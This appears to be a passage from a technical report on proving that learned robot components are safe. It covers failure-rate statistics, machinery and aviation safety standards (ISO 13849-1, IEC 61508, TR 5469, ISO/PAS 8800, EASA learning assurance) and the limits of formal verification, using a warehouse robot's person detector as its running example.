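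Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a low failure rate, such as being 90% sure that a learned detector fails less than once in 10 million hours, can come from simulation, from the record of similar systems, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that avoids machine learning. The last of these is a good source of confidence in the warehouse robot's scanner, but it gives no reason to be confident in the detector itself.

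The record of similar systems is also hard to use. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2) (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). A company whose last eight detectors had all met the goal could therefore claim a 90% chance that the ninth would too. But to know that the eight had met it, the company would have needed about 30 million failure-free hours for each. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore suits robots whose safety depends mainly on a conventional monitor, but it is much less useful for a detector that has to protect people on its own.

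*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) continues work on the method by deriving the worst-case probability that software will complete a given number of future operations without failing. A fleet owner deciding whether to keep robots at work for another year may find this more useful than a bound on the failure rate.

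### Testing the rare cases on purpose

A robot in ordinary use mostly encounters easy scenes. Engineers can save a lot of testing by dividing the possible inputs into groups, testing each group separately, and adding up the groups' failure probabilities, each weighted by how often the robot encounters that group.

In the warehouse where one encounter in 10,000 involves a crouching worker, it would take 30 million encounters in normal operation to see 3,000 crouching workers, but a test team could stage 3,000 such encounters in a few weeks. If the detector misses none, its miss probability for crouching workers is below 0.1%, so they add less than one miss per 10 million encounters to the overall miss rate. For a site where one encounter in 100 involves a crouching worker, the engineer can reuse the test results and recalculate with the new share.

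This saving depends on knowing the groups and their shares, and on staged workers looking like real ones. A group that nobody thought of, such as people in reflective jackets behind pallet trucks, gets a share of zero and so is left out of the sum. Using smaller groups makes it more reasonable to treat everything in a group as alike, but it also means testing far more groups. With camera images, the number of groups soon becomes unmanageable.

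In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues divide up the robot's physical situation, such as its position and speed, rather than images. They use recorded runs to estimate how often the vision system reports each position when the robot is somewhere else, and they give each estimate as a range to allow for limited data. A program then searches all the possibilities within those ranges for the worst-case chance of an unsafe run.

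When a robot moves to a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect fresh runs and calculate the probability that the vision system's behaviour still falls within the old ranges. This gives a guarantee such as 90% confidence that at least 99% of runs will be safe. The confidence drops if the new environment differs too much from the old one. They tested the method on a synthetic route-following task and a simulated hill-climbing car, and it reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

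In return, they have to assume that the control program and the physics of the robot's motion are known exactly. That is a fair approximation for a wheeled base with a conventional planner, but it does not fit the grasping policy, which never outputs a position to compare with the true one.

Simulation makes rare cases even easier to test. In importance sampling, the engineer shows the detector crouching workers in half of the simulated encounters instead of one in 10,000, and counts each miss of a crouching worker as 1/5,000 of a miss to correct for the higher frequency. These misses then turn up thousands of times sooner. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

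Simulated miles count as evidence only if the simulated scenes cause the same mistakes as real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing has made enormous tests possible, and that the doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the method of judging answers. More runs do not remove this doubt. If an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, and has no other evidence for that case, even a billion simulated encounters cannot justify more than 90% confidence that the failure rate is low enough.

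### Deciding which of two policies is better

Many decisions about learned robots don't require knowing the absolute failure rate. A company with a new grasping policy mainly wants to know whether it beats the old one, and a small experiment is enough if the difference is large. Agia's bookshelf test ran only 25 trials of each policy and found success rates of 44% and 84%. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, distinguishing a 90% success rate from 95% takes over 400 trials of each policy, and distinguishing 99% from 99.9% takes about a thousand.

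Robot trials are slow, so engineers may want to check the results as they come in and stop when the new policy seems to be ahead. Sequential tests account for these repeated checks. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check raises the chance of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better.

A simple sequential test compares a new policy with an old one by running both on the same scenes and keeping a score that starts at 1. The score rises by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the policies are equally good, the gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every scene and declare the new policy better as soon as it reaches 20, which can happen after eight scenes if only the new policy succeeds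 in each.

The saving is greatest when one policy is clearly better. If one policy succeeds 99% of the time and the other 99.9%, their results differ in only about one scene in 90, so even eight straight wins would take about 700 scenes. The engineer also has to set up each scene the same way for both policies and keep conditions steady throughout the test. If a shelf gets emptier during the day, for example, running one policy in the morning and the other in the afternoon would spoil the comparison, but alternating them would not.

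## What do machine safety standards ask that a neural network cannot easily supply?

The warehouse robot's laser scanner now stops the arm when a person is near. Suppose the designer wants cameras and the learned person detector to do this instead, so that the robot no longer halts for every pallet. ISO 13849-1 and IEC 61508 require similar steps. The designer works out which safety level the function needs, chooses an architecture, calculates how often the hardware fails, and controls design errors through the development process.

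### The required level and the definition of a person

ISO 13849-1 bases the required performance level (PL) on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed to the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. A blow from the arm could break bones, and people work in the aisles all day, so the required level is PL d if the arm moves slowly enough for a worker to step back and PL e if it doesn't.

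None of these questions concerns the technology. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, confirms that the level a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. At PL d, the limit is therefore 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour for both the trained detector and a set of relays.

The designer then has to specify the function. Distances and reaction times are easy to write down, but "person" is hard to define. TR 5469 gives the example of a car that must detect every pedestrian, and raises the question of how a specification could cover all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. A list for the warehouse might include people who are crouching, lying down or hidden behind a box they are carrying, but someone could always add another case.

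Standards for safety sensors avoid having to define a person by specifying something measurable. Test houses, for example, check a laser scanner with a cylinder about as thick as a leg. TR 5469 points out that two such standards, IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, break person detection down into technology-independent requirements, such as a certain number of pixels returning a value within a stated tolerance. Such requirements suit a network that measures distance but are less helpful for one that has to recognise people, because a camera can capture every pixel of a reflective jacket correctly while the network fails to recognise the worker wearing it.

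### Architecture and failure rates

ISO 13849-1 sorts architectures into categories. In Category 3, a common choice for PL d, no single fault may disable the safety function, so designers usually build two channels that can each stop the machine.

Suppose each channel, made up of a camera, a computer and a contactor, has a dangerous failure rate λ of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in 57 years. On its own, one channel would reach only PL c. Two channels fail together if one develops a hidden fault and the other fails before anyone finds it, or if a single event disables both. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect, and β is the share that hits both channels at once. Over a working life of T hours, the combined rate is roughly:

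dangerous failure rate ≈ λ²(1 − DC)T + βλ

The first term comes from hidden faults, which appear in either channel at a combined rate of 2λ(1 − DC). Each lasts T/2 on average, and the other channel fails during that time with probability λT/2. With a life of 20 years, 90% diagnostic coverage and a β of 2%, the result is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within PL d. Raising the coverage to 99% lowers it to about 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is low enough for PL e.

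Designers usually read the result from a table in ISO 13849-1. The table assumes a β of 2% for designs that score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of protections against shared failures, such as separate wiring and surge protection. IEC 61508 has more detailed formulas. It also limits the SIL a designer can claim according to how many hardware faults the system tolerates and what share of its failures are safe or detected.

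The trained weights have no failure rate, λ, to enter in the calculation. Since the standards set no numerical failure target for software, the designer leaves the weights out, which treats their failure rate as zero. The calculation then gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ failures an hour for the safety function. At one miss in 10,000 people and 20 people an hour, its detector fails 0.002 times an hour, about 18,000 times as often. The hardware figure is correct, but it omits nearly all the occasions on which the robot would fail to stop.

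The standards' vocabulary also fits neural networks poorly. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) gives the standard definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that may reduce a unit's ability to do its job. When a detector misses a crouching worker because its training images included none, an engineer who inspects the robot will find every part working normally. The nearest thing to a fault is the gap in the training data, which does not appear on any component list.

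Hardware faults can also corrupt a network's output, but existing methods handle these faults well. TR 5469 cites research suggesting that deep networks are not very vulnerable to random bit errors. Engineers can test this by deliberately altering individual weights and checking whether the output changes.

### Self-tests and shared blind spots

ISO 13849-1 lists typical diagnostic coverage for common self-tests. For example, monitoring a relay through mechanically linked contacts is rated at 99%, because it detects a welded contact the next time the relay should open. A designer could similarly test the detector by feeding it a stored picture of a person every minute. This would reveal a broken processor or corrupted weights, but a detector that cannot recognise crouching workers would still pass.

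More ambitious monitors check for unfamiliar images, implausible outputs or unusual activity inside the network. But according to TR 5469, classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. An engineer can list nearly all the ways a relay fails, but to claim 90% coverage for a network's monitor, the designer would have to know that it catches nine in ten of all dangerous misses, including those nobody has seen yet. The 93% that Agia's monitor achieved in simulation would count as medium coverage, but the figure applies only to the tasks simulated.

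Shared failures are an even harder problem. Two channels with the same weights fail on the same inputs, so β, the fraction of failures common to both channels, is 100% for these failures. TR 5469 suggests making the networks different by using separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors.

To meet PL d, two detectors that each miss one person in 10,000 could share no more than about 0.05% of their misses. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour at 20 encounters an hour, which meets PL d. If they shared 2% of their misses, the share the standard assumes for well-protected hardware, the rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, 40 times the limit.

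By the zero-failure bound, showing this would take about 6,000 misses by one detector, with the other detector missing none of the same cases. Collecting that many misses in normal operation would take 60 million encounters, as many as testing a single detector for PL d. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no failures in common. Simulation would be faster, but the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces the scenes that cause both detectors to fail.

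### The software process

For conventional software, IEC 61508 relies on a development process to prevent systematic failures. Engineers write safety requirements, design an architecture and then modules to meet them, write the code, and test each level against the matching specification. The standard's tables list techniques for every stage and how strongly each is recommended at each safety integrity level (SIL).

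Traceability connects these stages. An engineer can trace the requirement "stop if an object is within 1.5 metres" to the lines of code that implement it and the test that checks it, but nobody can identify the weights that implement "detect crouching workers". TR 5469 explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces the specification, so the requirements are only implicit in thousands of pictures.

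This also makes fixes hard to isolate. In conventional design, engineers try to keep safety measures from interfering with each other so that they can check each one separately. If a team retrains a network with added pictures of crouching workers, the network may also respond differently to workers on ladders.

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. The strictest form in IEC 61508 requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program stops the arm when "the object is close and the arm is moving", the tests must vary closeness and movement separately. A typical network has few such decisions, because it performs the same sequence of multiplications on every image. A test with one photograph of an empty wall can therefore reach 100% line coverage without checking whether the network can find a person.

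TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508 and rates most of the techniques as applicable to AI. But this part of the report covers elements that can comply with existing standards, and many of its ratings separate the software that runs a network from the network itself. Coding rules, for example, work for the mathematical libraries but are very difficult to apply to the trained model. Formal proof is possible for portions of the code but hardly for the whole application. Limits on program size have to become limits on the number of nodes, layers or connections.

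A designer could therefore apply many recommended techniques and still learn little about the network's weights. The software tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 have one entry on AI, which advises against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469 notes that this entry is under review.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 reviews the old techniques and also describes a way to classify AI applications. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. The classification first assigns a usage level based on how close the AI is to a safety function. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the warehouse robot.

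| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, and able to make its decisions automatically | Person detector that triggers or overrides the stop |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make its decisions automatically | Network that checks the scanner's data for signs of a dirty window |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, where the resulting function can decide automatically | Tool that generates the stop logic |
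| B2 | Used only to develop the safety-related system, where the resulting function cannot decide automatically | Tool that helps write a diagnostic routine |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Person detector that slows the robot early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | Grasping policy on its own computer, behind enforced limits |

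The other axis is the technology class. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing safety standards. A simple linear formula might qualify if they understand every parameter. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but extra methods can supply the missing evidence. In Class III, no known methods can supply it. One component can contain parts from different classes. The library code that runs a network may be Class I, but according to TR 5469, the deep learning models themselves are more likely to be Class II or III.

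The advice in TR 5469 depends on both the level and the class. Designers can rely on existing standards for Class I at every level and for any class at Level D. For Class II at Levels A1 to C, they have to assemble a suitable set of requirements from existing standards and the methods that TR 5469 reviews. For Class III at those levels, no suitable set was known when TR 5469 was published. AI that keeps learning while in use is restricted to Level D.

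When the scanner controls the emergency stop, the robot's person detector is at Level C, because it affects how often the scanner has to act. The detector moves to Level A1 if it replaces the scanner or can override it. Its class, II or III, depends on whether the team can find convincing methods for everything the standards leave open. Class II is more plausible, because a tester can at least compare each detection with the ground truth.

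The grasping policy is at Level C or D. It has no intermediate output to check, so a cautious assessor might well put it in Class III. A Class III policy would have no recognised route to approval at Level C, but its class would not matter at Level D. The manufacturer therefore has a strong reason to separate the policy from the safety function, for example with an independent scanner and conventional speed limits. If the manufacturer instead claimed that the policy itself keeps the arm away from people, the policy would be a Class III component at Level A1.

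While the report was still a draft, two researchers at the German accident insurers' safety institute criticised its classes in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. They object that the classes depend only on compliance with functional safety standards, and not on features of the technology, even though the report was written because those standards don't address AI. They also point out that the usage levels ignore how dangerous the whole machine is. The published version still defines the classes by compliance, so two competent teams could put the same detector in different classes because one team knows more methods.

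### The three-stage principle

For a Class II component, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and producing outputs from new inputs. At each stage, the team lists the properties it wants, such as robustness to a dirty lens, and breaks them into more specific topics. It then chooses methods for each topic and sets criteria for accepting the results. The team also has to make an overall argument connecting these criteria to a general test of acceptable risk, such as whether risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

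One of the report's worked examples closely resembles the warehouse robot. In it, a mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and cameras feed images to a network that estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Conventional software turns these distances into a 3D view and triggers a protective stop if anything is too close. The network is at Level A1, and the report places it in Class II.

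In the example, the team has to answer questions such as how to specify the network's task, what happens if the workplace differs from the training environment, and how to verify performance. For verification, the team has to define a correct output, measure errors for single pixels, whole images, image sequences and the full data set, and relate the results to existing standards for safety sensors. It also has to decide in advance what will count as complete testing.

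This is a sensible way to organise the work, but the example does not show that the work would succeed. It covers only one property, verifiability, in detail, and gives no error limit, failure rate or performance level. It is also an easier case than the person detector, because distance is a physical quantity with a true value for every pixel.

The report's substitute for traceability is more practical. The team starts from the hazard analysis and checks whether every dangerous scenario has matching data, whether the data include all reasonable variations of each scenario, whether the data are sufficient in amount and variety, and whether the results stay stable under small changes that a person would consider irrelevant. An assessor could then trace the hazard "robot fails to stop for a crouching worker" to a set of pictures and a test result, though still not to any weights.

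Checking every variation soon becomes impossible, so the report suggests covering every combination of two features for medium requirements. Suppose the team varies posture, clothing, lighting, distance and what partly hides the person, with four options for each. That gives 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen scenes contain every possible pair. Those scenes include only a quarter of the combinations of any three features, so a detector that misses a worker crouching behind a pallet truck in a reflective jacket could easily pass. For stricter requirements, the report mentions covering combinations of three features, which here takes at least 64 scenes. Covering larger combinations still doesn't test features that nobody listed.

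### The planned specification, TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the planned successor to the technical report of the same title. The committee registered the first part as a project in May 2024. That part contains requirements, which the technical report lacked. The German standards body DIN describes them as intended for use with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* lists the second part as guidance, and the third contains examples.

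The specification was still a draft in August 2026. Comments on the committee draft of its third part closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Manufacturers can therefore study the drafts but cannot yet claim conformity with a published specification. Some companies have already started preparing. MassRobotics' *Understanding ISO/IEC TS 22440* advertises a two-day course based on the latest draft.

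BSI says the scope remains the same as that of TR 5469, with specific details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. A member of a robotics committee at the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), who heard the approach presented at the 2026 European Robotics Forum, described it as fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring. Gaps in the data, drift and limits in the model's design count as faults, so the analysis includes them even though they would not appear in a list of components. Developers have to state performance with a confidence level, based on representative data. A separate AI monitor checks for declining performance after the robot enters service.

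This would fill several of the gaps in the detector's case, but it would not make the evidence cheaper to collect.

### Can the existing standards stretch?

A committee member at the IET regards the new AI documents as an extension of ISO 10218-1:2025, the safety standard for industrial robots. Much of the existing procedure carries over to a robot with a learned detector, including the risk assessment, the required safety level and the hardware calculation. IEC 61508 also lists probabilistic testing among its software techniques, so it already has a place for statistical evidence.

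Earlier guidance on machinery took the same approach, within limits. ANSI's *Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (2020) applies functional safety principles to AI and is meant to help safety engineers and data scientists understand each other. An ISO report listed in AI Standards Hub's *Safety of machinery — Relationship with ISO 12100* (2021) covers how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment but excludes applications designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects.

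Sceptics reply that the parts that carry over were never in doubt. The provider of the course at MassRobotics argues that traditional standards were not built for adaptive, data-driven technology. The provider has a commercial interest in that argument, but TR 5469 also acknowledges that complex, incompletely defined environments create a kind of uncertainty that current functional safety assessments do not cover. The old process prevents systematic failures by making engineers write down what the software should do and check each piece against it. A network's misses are systematic failures, but the network has no written rules to check against and no separate pieces to check.

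IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) takes a position in between. It calls for developers to justify AI against the principles of existing standards but allows for different methods, which leaves a gap for "alternative safety arguments" to fill. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large. Road-vehicle and aviation engineers have developed these alternative arguments further by closely examining how a model was trained.

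The sceptics have the stronger case for the person detector, at least when it has to protect people by itself. A designer can extend the standards to a network that measures distance, because existing sensor standards already define a correct answer and how to test it. For a detector that has to recognise people, the designer would have to replace most of the software process with statistical evidence, and an assessor would have to accept a test set in place of a definition of "person". For a grasping policy with a safety function of its own, TR 5469 provides neither a definition of correct behaviour nor a method for assessing it.

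## Can a trained model be approved by how it was developed?

Nobody can trace a safety requirement to particular weights, so road-vehicle and aviation engineers propose tracing it to the training data. The developers state what the component must do and under which conditions, work out what images they need, record how they trained the model, and have other people test it. An assessor then reviews the records and, if they are satisfactory, approves the model.

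Assessors already approve conventional software largely by how it was developed. Decades of use support the inference that such software rarely fails when it is developed carefully, but trained models have no comparable history.

### Harm without a fault

Road-vehicle engineers use separate standards for faults and poor performance. ISO 26262 covers electronic failures and software design errors. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that a vehicle causes while every part works as designed.

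ISO 21448 attributes such harm to a functional insufficiency combined with a triggering condition. The insufficiency is a limit in the specification or performance, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that makes that limit dangerous. The warehouse robot's insufficiency is that its detector cannot recognise crouching people, and the triggering condition is someone restocking a bottom shelf. Engineers can address the insufficiency by retraining the detector, or the triggering condition by keeping the robot out of aisles where people are restocking.

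The safety analysis therefore covers failure to detect a worker even when no component is faulty. Developers also sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones through simulation and long test drives. The search has no natural end, and estimating the remaining danger requires the same statistical testing as before.

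### A stop-sign detector on paper

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, sets out a development process based on this thinking. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by BSI, applies this process to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example covers only functional insufficiencies and leaves hardware faults to ISO 26262.

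The team starts from the number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles that the vehicle's safety analysis allows. It derives requirements for the network from that number, the braking distance, the camera's frame rate and how many frames the vehicle needs to confirm a sign. Each later stage produces documents (the "work products") for the assessor.

| Stage | What the team does | Work products |
|---|---|---|
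| Safety requirements | Requires detection in 95% of frames when a stop sign is within 80 metres, with the position correct to within 1.2 metres | Definition of the input space, safety requirements, known insufficiencies |
| Design | Converts these into a minimum model score of 0.90, trains many candidates and picks one | Architecture, development process, trained component |
| Data | Sets requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the pictures | Dataset requirements, dataset life cycle, safety analyses |
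| Verification and validation | Tests the model on separate pictures, then checks it inside the vehicle's system | Verification and validation reports, integrated system |

There is also a limit on false alarms, since a car that brakes for an advertising board may cause a rear-end collision.

The process is most clearly useful at the data stage. The team has about 52,000 pictures from German roads, covering 43 classes of sign, for a vehicle that will drive in Britain. It removes signs that British roads do not have and confirms that the two cameras are comparable. It trains the labellers to draw each box around the whole sign even when something hides part of it. When it finds too few pictures of heavy rain, it adds synthetic ones. A test on held-out German pictures would not have revealed the irrelevant signs, because the test would have included them too.

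For verification, people who did not develop the model assemble a new set of pictures. They include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. They also add artificial haze to find out when the model fails. The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but someone still has to establish how thick a real fog that image filter setting represents.

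### Gaps between the steps

Each step in this chain replaces one requirement with another that is easier to test, but meeting the new requirement does not always satisfy the old one. The model score is mean average precision, which combines the share of real signs the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A detector that finds 90% of stop signs, never finds the others and raises no false alarms scores 0.90. It would pass the model requirement but fail the 95% requirement that the model requirement replaced. Hawkins does say that the team has to justify the threshold against the original requirements. Here that would mean raising it to at least 0.95.

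The figure of 95% of frames has a similar weakness. A vehicle that captures 60 frames of each sign will almost never miss a sign completely if the misses are random. But if they cluster on faded or damaged signs, the detector can achieve 95% and still miss one sign in 20 completely. The vehicle's limit is on missed signs, so the testers have to count signs as well as frames.

The data requirements also include pictures of every feasible combination of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. With 43 classes of sign, that makes about 74,000 cases, but there are only 52,000 pictures. Some combinations cannot occur, and synthetic pictures can fill gaps, but many cases would have one picture or none.

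Hawkins simplified the example to illustrate the method, and a real team could tighten all of these figures. An assessor would still have to check the reasoning that connects the documents, because even a complete file can contain a bad conversion.

### Aviation's learning assurance

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls its version "learning assurance". The 2024 second issue of its concept paper on machine learning defines this as planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements and works on data it was not trained on.

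Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version for trained models is a W. The team sets requirements, prepares data and trains the model on the way down, then verifies the trained model on the way up. It goes down again to convert the model for the aircraft's computer, and back up to verify the converted version in its system. If a check fails, the team returns to an earlier step. A late step is to check whether the verification was complete.

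The learned component and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs form a "constituent" with its own operating domain. This domain includes conditions that matter mainly to the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. It can be narrower than the domain of the whole system. For example, the warehouse robot might work in any aisle, while its detector needs a minimum light level. The constituent then needs a way to detect when conditions leave its domain.

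The team can check whether the data are complete by dividing the operating domain into small cells, such as a range of brightness combined with a range of distance, and counting the examples in each. It can check whether the data are representative by comparing their distribution with the one expected in operation. Standard statistical tests can do this for brightness or altitude, but they are too superficial for whole images. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list all possible backgrounds, and that judging completeness requires case-by-case work and expert opinion. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also finds that EASA gives little guidance on how to turn assumptions about operation into an operating domain and then into a network.

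The test pictures must be independent of the training pictures. If the team changes the model after a poor test result, the test set may no longer count as independent, and the team may need a new one. This rule is sensible but laborious to follow, particularly for a robot whose test cases take people hours to stage.

EASA also asks for evidence of stability. The team checks whether small changes in the training data, or a different random start, would produce a very different model. It then checks whether sensor noise changes the finished model's outputs anywhere in the operating domain. Performance tests have to cover every pair of domain parameters, which leaves the gap already described for pairwise testing.

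The second half of the W deals with differences between the trained network and the version that runs on the machine, a problem that robot makers share. Engineers often train a network on large computers and then compress it to fit the machine, for example by removing connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. The compressed network can give different answers in borderline cases. Under learning assurance, the team treats any compression that changes the model's behaviour as part of training and verifies the result. The team also reruns the test set on the converted model and explains any differences, including those caused by the hardware or the mathematical libraries.

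The hardware itself may be difficult to approve. Existing avionics guidance does not account for some features of graphics processors, such as the complex interference between parallel calculations. EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), written with the Swiss company Daedalean, has an appendix on these difficulties.

### Limits on the error with new data

A model usually does better on the pictures it learned from than on new ones. The difference between its error rates in training and in operation is the generalisation gap, and EASA asks developers for a numerical limit on it. One classic formula gives a limit that holds with probability 1 − δ after training on N examples:

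gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of examples that this type of model could fit no matter how they were labelled. The limit falls as the amount of data grows and rises with d.

If d is one million, which is modest for an image network, the team would need about 730 million pictures to guarantee a gap below ten percentage points, and about 124 billion for a gap below one point. The warehouse detector may miss only one person in 20 million at PL d, and guaranteeing a gap that small would take about 10²² pictures. With 52,000 pictures, the formula does not apply, because N has to be larger than d. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large models unless the amount of training data is unreasonably large.

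The alternative is to calculate a limit from the test set, which works for a model of any size. With n independent test pictures, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most √(ln 20 / 2n), with 95% confidence. The stop-sign team sets aside about 10,400 pictures, a fifth of its total, for internal tests, which gives a margin of 1.2 percentage points. If the team uses the same pictures to choose the best of 100 candidates, the margin grows to 1.9 points, because the best candidate may have scored well by chance.

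Margins like these are useful for a grasping policy that succeeds 90% of the time but far too wide for a safety function. Even a perfect score is not enough, because by the zero-failure bound, 10,400 correct answers out of 10,400 show only that the error rate is below about 0.03%, which is about 6,000 times the limit for the warehouse detector. Showing that the detector meets its limit with these formulas would therefore take as much testing as the process was supposed to replace. The formulas also assume that the pictures in operation come from the same distribution as the test pictures.

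### What a proof about a network covers

Testing checks a sample of a network's possible inputs, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a rule holds for every input in a given range. Many networks consist of units that output zero for a negative value and pass a positive value on unchanged. A solver can therefore treat the network as a very large set of linear cases and search for an input that breaks the rule. Showing that no such input exists proves the rule for that range.

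The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues examined 45 networks that approximate the system's decision tables. Each had five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. For most of these networks, they proved that an aircraft would not get the advice "clear of conflict" while an intruder was straight ahead and approaching. They found counterexamples to some other rules, and some searches timed out. The 300 hidden units can each be on or off, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, so the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

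OpenVLA, the instruction-following policy mentioned earlier, has about seven billion weights, roughly half a million times as many as one of these networks. Image inputs add another difficulty, because nobody can write a rule that covers all the pixel patterns that show a crouching worker. In ACAS Xu, the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define what "straight ahead and approaching" means.

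Later tools can handle image networks with millions of weights, but they typically prove only a local property, that small changes to one particular picture do not change the answer. If the detector misses a worker in the original picture, a successful proof would confirm that it also misses her in every slightly altered copy. EASA's 2024 paper also describes formal methods as promising but apparently limited to local evaluations.

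Local proofs still have uses. EASA suggests using formal methods to search for inputs that mislead a network, which the team can then add to the training data. It also suggests using them to check whether the network kept the properties that matter when it was converted for the aircraft's computer. A proof that a robot running a large grasping policy never hits anyone would also have to cover the arm, the camera and how people move, over thousands of successive decisions in which each movement changes the next image.

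### From good process to low failure rate

A disciplined development process makes a test result more credible because it rules out many ordinary mistakes, such as test pictures leaking into the training set or labels that cut off half a sign. But if a credible test shows that the detector misses one person in 10,000, even flawless records do not lower that rate.

A good development process could still reduce the amount of testing needed. In the conservative Bayesian calculation for PL d, raising the assessor's initial confidence from 50% to 90% cut the required testing by three quarters, and good development records might justify such a rise.

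Inferring from the development process that a detector will rarely fail would require a track record of detectors built the same way and known to be reliable in service. No such record exists for learned safety functions at this level. The process therefore supports a claim that the team worked carefully, but 90% confidence in a very low failure rate rests mostly on analogy with conventional software.

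Aircraft engineers assign development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. For models trained on labelled data, EASA says it will at first accept no learned items at level A or B, because experience is limited and methods for some of the hardest objectives are missing. For models trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. It will accept no models that keep learning in service.

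Level C normally applies to failures that airliner rules allow up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. The upper limit for PL d is ten times stricter. The two scales measure different things and can't be converted exactly, but a robot maker who wants to rely on a learned detector alone for a PL d stop function would be asking for more trust than EASA is initially prepared to give.

### Approvals and drafts so far

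In aviation, the development process is already a condition of approval. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet the objectives in the first issue of the concept paper.

The most prominent candidate for approval is PilotEye, a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic using a neural network supplied by Daedalean. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the US Federal Aviation Administration in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the application in parallel. Daedalean's roadmap aimed for certification at level C in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence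 concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager forecast that an unnamed AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. None of these sources reports that a certificate was issued. Even if PilotEye has since been certified, it assists a pilot who is also looking out of the window.

The general rules are also still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI regulations. The proposal sets common standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, for systems that assist people or work with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026), comments on the first proposal had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second, which will apply the common rules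 to individual areas of aviation.

The industry standard is also behind schedule. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, are writing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

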